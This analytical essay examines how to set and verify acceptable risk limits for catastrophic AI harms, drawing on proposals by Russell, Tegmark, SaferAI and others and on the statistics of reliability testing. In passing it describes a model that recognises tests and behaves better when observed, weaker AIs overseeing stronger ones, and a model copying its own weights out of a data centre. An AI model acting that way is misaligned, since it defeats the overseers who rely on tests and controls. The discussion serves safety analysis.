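Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested the strictest limit on catastrophic risk. In pre-trial testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, he said humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He compared this with the background risk from asteroids. The limit would allow an average of 80 deaths a year among eight billion people, although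 either nobody or everybody would die.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell also derives a limit from nuclear power. He reasons that if society accepts a reactor meltdown once in ten million years, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year, a thousand times higher than his starting figure. Extinction is also far more than 10 or 100 times worse than a meltdown, so a stricter multiple would be easy to defend. The first objection would loosen the limit and the second would tighten it, so the limit is better understood as a judgement than as a derivation.

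Russell concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. The same article cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%. Spread evenly over a century, that is 1 in 1,000 per year, or 100,000 times Russell's limit; over ten years, it is a million times the limit. Pichai's figure is a guess, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be at least 100 times the limit.

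Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants developers to calculate a probability before they build superintelligent AI. He and three students call it the Compton constant, the chance that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Arthur Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the first atomic bomb test after calculations put the odds of a runaway fusion reaction slightly below one in three million, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian report from May 2025. (Other accounts of the interview give three in a million.)

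Tegmark and his students had to base their estimates on games, without the known physics that Compton's colleagues could use. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often a weaker AI would successfully oversee one strong enough to win about ten contests for every one it lost. The estimates range from about 9% to 52%, depending on the game. Nobody knows how well such games predict control over a real superintelligence. Tegmark puts the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, but his proposal does not set a maximum acceptable risk.

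*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, recommends that developers state a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity per unit of time. If severity is hard to quantify, they can describe a scenario instead. The paper's example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This would be very permissive as a real limit, since it would allow roughly one such attack per decade. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and developers should publish their own until regulators do.

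*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of harms, including discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The Berkeley researchers decline to recommend definitive likelihoods. They advise developers and governments to compare each model with a suitable base case, decide what counts as a substantial increase in risk, and leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimate. This approach suits harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination, but a regulator would still have to choose the size of the margin.

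The most concrete engineering proposal, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), concerns narrower systems. Under it, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies, and engineers then test whether the system meets it. For a car's automatic emergency brake, the paper adopts aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours and divides it among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise.

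| Proposed by | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 1 in 100 million per year | Human extinction | Natural background risk; nuclear meltdowns |
| Max Tegmark | No maximum | Loss of control over superintelligent AI | Compton's calculation before the first bomb test |
| Campos and colleagues | 10% per year | Damage to critical infrastructure | Example of a format |
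| Raman and colleagues | No definitive likelihood | Severe harms of eight kinds | Increase over a base case, with a safety margin |
| Levy and Perl | 1 in a billion per hour | Failure of an emergency brake | Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures |

### What the public would accept

A survey can partly check Russell's testimony about what people would accept. Researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It also reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would reject a 1% risk of catastrophe even in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

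These answers don't yield a single number. Russell's limit allows a total risk of about one in a million over a century. Half of the respondents rejected a risk 10,000 times higher, but the other half did not, at least when the benefits were enormous. Many people may also take "as safe as aviation" to mean strict official checks rather than a particular chance of death.

The question about delay is better evidence than the 1978 Oregon survey because the Australians had to weigh safety against a wait for new technology, though only hypothetically, while the Oregon participants could ask for more safety without giving anything up. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so the survey is at least decent evidence that Australians do not want developers alone to choose the acceptable level of risk.

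The figure in Noetel's title, 4,000 times the danger of flying, needs more caution because it compares a forecast with an accident record. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times as many is 600,000, which Noetel compares to five airliners crashing every day. The figure for AI relies on forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% or more, not on recorded deaths. If the forecasters were ten times too pessimistic, AI would be 400 times as dangerous as flying.

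### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

A limit on risk can be useful even if nobody can measure each new model's risk precisely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

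Suppose a regulator allows one model to add at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help. If the model can guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure, it raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 20,000. The added risk is about

20 × 1/20,000 = 1 in 1,000 per year

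This is ten times the limit. The ability to guide a novice through the procedure therefore becomes a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards that stop at least nine groups in ten. The developer can test for the ability and measure the safeguards without recalculating the risk for every release.

Campos and colleagues describe the same relationship between tolerance, capability and safeguards, and point out that any two determine the third. If the best available safeguards stop only half of the groups, the developer has to limit what the model can do.

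Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company divide safety spending consistently between the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for managers to decide afterwards that whatever risk they find is acceptable. Companies that consider only whether a capability could cause a disaster, and not how likely that disaster is, may set some thresholds too strictly.

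But they do not want a risk threshold to decide a release automatically, because the estimates are too unreliable. In the example, if only 2 groups a year would try instead of 20, the model would just meet the limit without any safeguards. If 200 groups would try, the safeguards would have to stop 99 in 100. A developer that wanted to release the model would have a strong incentive to find an analyst who believed the lower estimate.

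This is a good argument against automatic rules, but letting the threshold only inform the decision restores some of the discretion that a threshold was meant to remove. A regulator could avoid this by setting the capability threshold itself or by prescribing the number of groups to assume, as the Dutch government prescribes failure rates for chemical plants. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Developers had made little use of the idea by December 2025, as shown by the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave them for risk tolerance.

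### How much testing a limit requires

Statisticians have a simple rule for how many trials it takes to show that failures are rare. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, engineers need a run so long that a system with rate p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

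(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, pn has to be about 3, and therefore

n ≈ 3/p

Showing that a model mishandles fewer than one request in 1,000 takes about 3,000 requests without a mistake. A single mistake raises the requirement to roughly 4,700. The same calculation applies to failures per hour, so showing a rate below one in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand identical systems running continuously would need 342 years.

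Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09/100 million) = 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths to average out chance. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

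These distances are more practical for a company with a large fleet. If 3,000 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 275 million miles in under two years. Checking the European Commission's indicative limit of one death in ten million hours would take 30 million hours of driving, or almost seven years for 1,500 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year. But the public has to share the road with the vehicles during testing. If the vehicles were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die on average over the 275 million miles. A society may accept that for cars, which it could withdraw after the first few deaths, but it can't test for human extinction in the same way.

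### Limits on proving very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot easily avoid these long tests. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers rates between one failure in ten million hours and one in a billion, and rejects two apparent shortcuts. One shortcut is to fix errors as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but this still takes too long because the last few errors appear so rarely.

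The other shortcut is redundancy. Like the two aircraft valves described earlier, a pair of programs will very rarely fail together if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming independence at that level requires watching the pair for about as long as it would take to test the pair directly. A 1986 experiment also gave good evidence against assuming independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

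Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers know only that a program has run without failing for some period, such as ten thousand hours (little more than a year), there is only about a 50% chance that it will run that long again without failing. To be confident that it would run for a billion hours without failing, they would need to be almost certain that it was reliable before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that careful development, experience with similar products, redundancy or mathematical proof could justify such certainty at this level of reliability.

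Aviation authorities accept critical software if its makers follow the DO-178 process standard. Levy and Perl write that nobody has attributed an airliner crash to the failure of software certified under it. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this claim only because the MCAS flight-control software worked as designed.

Levy and Perl's own method does not escape the arithmetic. For each test image, engineers add random disturbances, fit a bell curve to the neural network's scores, and read the chance of an error from the tail of the curve. They average the results over many images and use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error, to calculate an upper bound. With 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, the standard form of that formula requires

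ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

A computer that processed a million images per second would need about 73,000 years to process as many as the formula requires. The formula requires so many because it makes no assumption about how the results are distributed. The zero-failure rule would need only 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same confidence.

The bell curve reduces the work needed for each image, but it would have to be accurate far out in the tail. In one check on a language model with random typing errors, the estimate was 94.44% and the true figure 94.61%. That gap is small for ordinary purposes, but it is 1.7 million times one in a billion. The method also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the network misses in perfect conditions. Levy and Perl have not yet certified a real system, and they acknowledge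 that their tests exclude attackers. Their division of labour is more valuable than their figure. For an acceptable failure rate of 1 in 1,000, both the test and the authority's decision would be manageable.

### Why AI makes the tests less informative

The zero-failure rule assumes that test cases resemble real ones. People keep finding new uses for general-purpose models, so 3,000 answers without a failure on past questions may reveal little about how a model will handle new ones. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

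Attackers make the sample even less representative, because they search for the requests that testers missed. A developer can hire people to attack its model, but if they fail, that shows only that they did not find a way in the time they had. There is no established method for converting that result into a probability that future attackers will succeed.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its normal behaviour. The developer usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises.

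The number of conversations people have with AI models makes low failure rates somewhat easier to demonstrate. If a service handled a billion conversations a day, three days without a failure would suggest a rate below one in a billion, provided that somebody could recognise every failure. This is a realistic way to measure common problems such as wrong dosages. But at that volume, even one failure in a billion would mean 365 failures a year, which is far too many if each could start a pandemic.

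A yearly limit on catastrophe does not get easier to check as usage grows. Showing an extinction risk below 1 in 100 million per year would take 300 million years of survival. Testers cannot shorten that time by running a thousand copies at once, as they can with a brake, because there is only one world to observe. Developers also replace their models every few months, and each new model might need its own safety record.

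### Estimates from risk models and experts

When nobody can measure a rate, analysts can estimate it from smaller steps. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each step is. They note that most published work on AI does only part of this. Capability tests, for example, measure one input to a risk model, but not how many attackers there are or how well their targets can defend themselves.

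The most informative estimates so far concern biological attacks. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but only to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and all orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

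Estimates like these can guide decisions even if they are several times too high or too low, because the same experts compared the risk with and without the safeguards. They are much weaker evidence that a limit has been met. The British gas engineers would allow an accident that kills 100,000 people at most once in ten million years. Even with safeguards, the added risk of 0.1 percentage points is 10,000 times that limit. The experts also misjudged the pace of AI. Most expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025.

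In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers at SaferAI modelled cyberattacks in more detail. They divided nine kinds of attack into steps and estimated how better AI scores on two hacking tests would change the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage. Some estimates came from human experts and others from language models simulating experts. Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to correct such models against real losses, which is impossible for events that have never happened.

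Estimates of a general catastrophe vary much more. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described researchers' odds of 10%, 20% or far higher, and noted that such figures can be shorthand for deep uncertainty. Bates' *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an older contest essay, calculated a probability of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but with uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude.

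Bates warns that an average can mislead when the uncertainty is this wide. Suppose an analyst thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. The average is about 3.4%, almost all of it from the highest value, while the median is 0.1%. A developer with a limit of 1% would pass if the law used the median and fail if it used the average. The average is the right figure for expected deaths, but the law would have to specify it, or developers would choose whichever figure suited them.

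Structured surveys reduce some of these problems. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used three rounds with 272 experts, who rated 24 risks by probability and severity. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers also asked how likely catastrophic harm was between 2025 and 2030 if people took pragmatic measures against it. This is a reasonable way to decide which risks deserve attention first, but experts who read the same papers can share the same mistakes, which more rounds will not remove.

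Researchers also cannot check how accurate experts are at very low probabilities. If forecasters give a thousand events a 1% chance each, about ten should happen, and researchers can see whether they do. Checking forecasts of 1 in 100 million the same way would require hundreds of millions of forecasts. Expert estimates can therefore give good reason to think that a model exceeds a strict limit, but hardly ever that it complies. If forecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, for example, the true risk could be a thousand times lower and still be well above 1 in 100 million per year.

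### Requirements without a failure rate

A regulator could instead require developers to rule out particular dangers, without estimating how often they would occur. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine such deterministic requirements with probability estimates. One such requirement in aviation is that no single failure may bring down an aircraft.

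Russell made a similar proposal to the US Senate before he suggested a number. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he wanted developers to prove that their systems would never copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A system that did any of these things would have to leave the market immediately. He described the proofs as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

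Such things are difficult to prove about a neural network. Levy and Perl report that a method for counting a network's errors exactly worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, but ran out of time after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. A more basic obstacle is that a proof needs an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour, which better methods would not provide. A programmer can define what it means for software to write outside its assigned memory, but nobody has an equally exact definition of helping a terrorist, since the same explanation of how a virus spreads could help either a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

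Physical restrictions are easier to check. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the only cable out of the data centre can carry 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who controlled every computer inside would need 2,000 days to copy the model over that cable. An inspector can examine the cable and the hardware that limits it, and the limit applies whether the thief is a foreign spy or the model itself. The inspector would also have to check for other exits, such as an employee with a hard drive.

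This is a strong substitute for a measured failure rate when the danger depends on something large leaving a building. It does not help when a single paragraph could cause the harm, because a model that answers the public has to send out paragraphs. In that case, regulators would still need estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model and how many the safeguards would stop.
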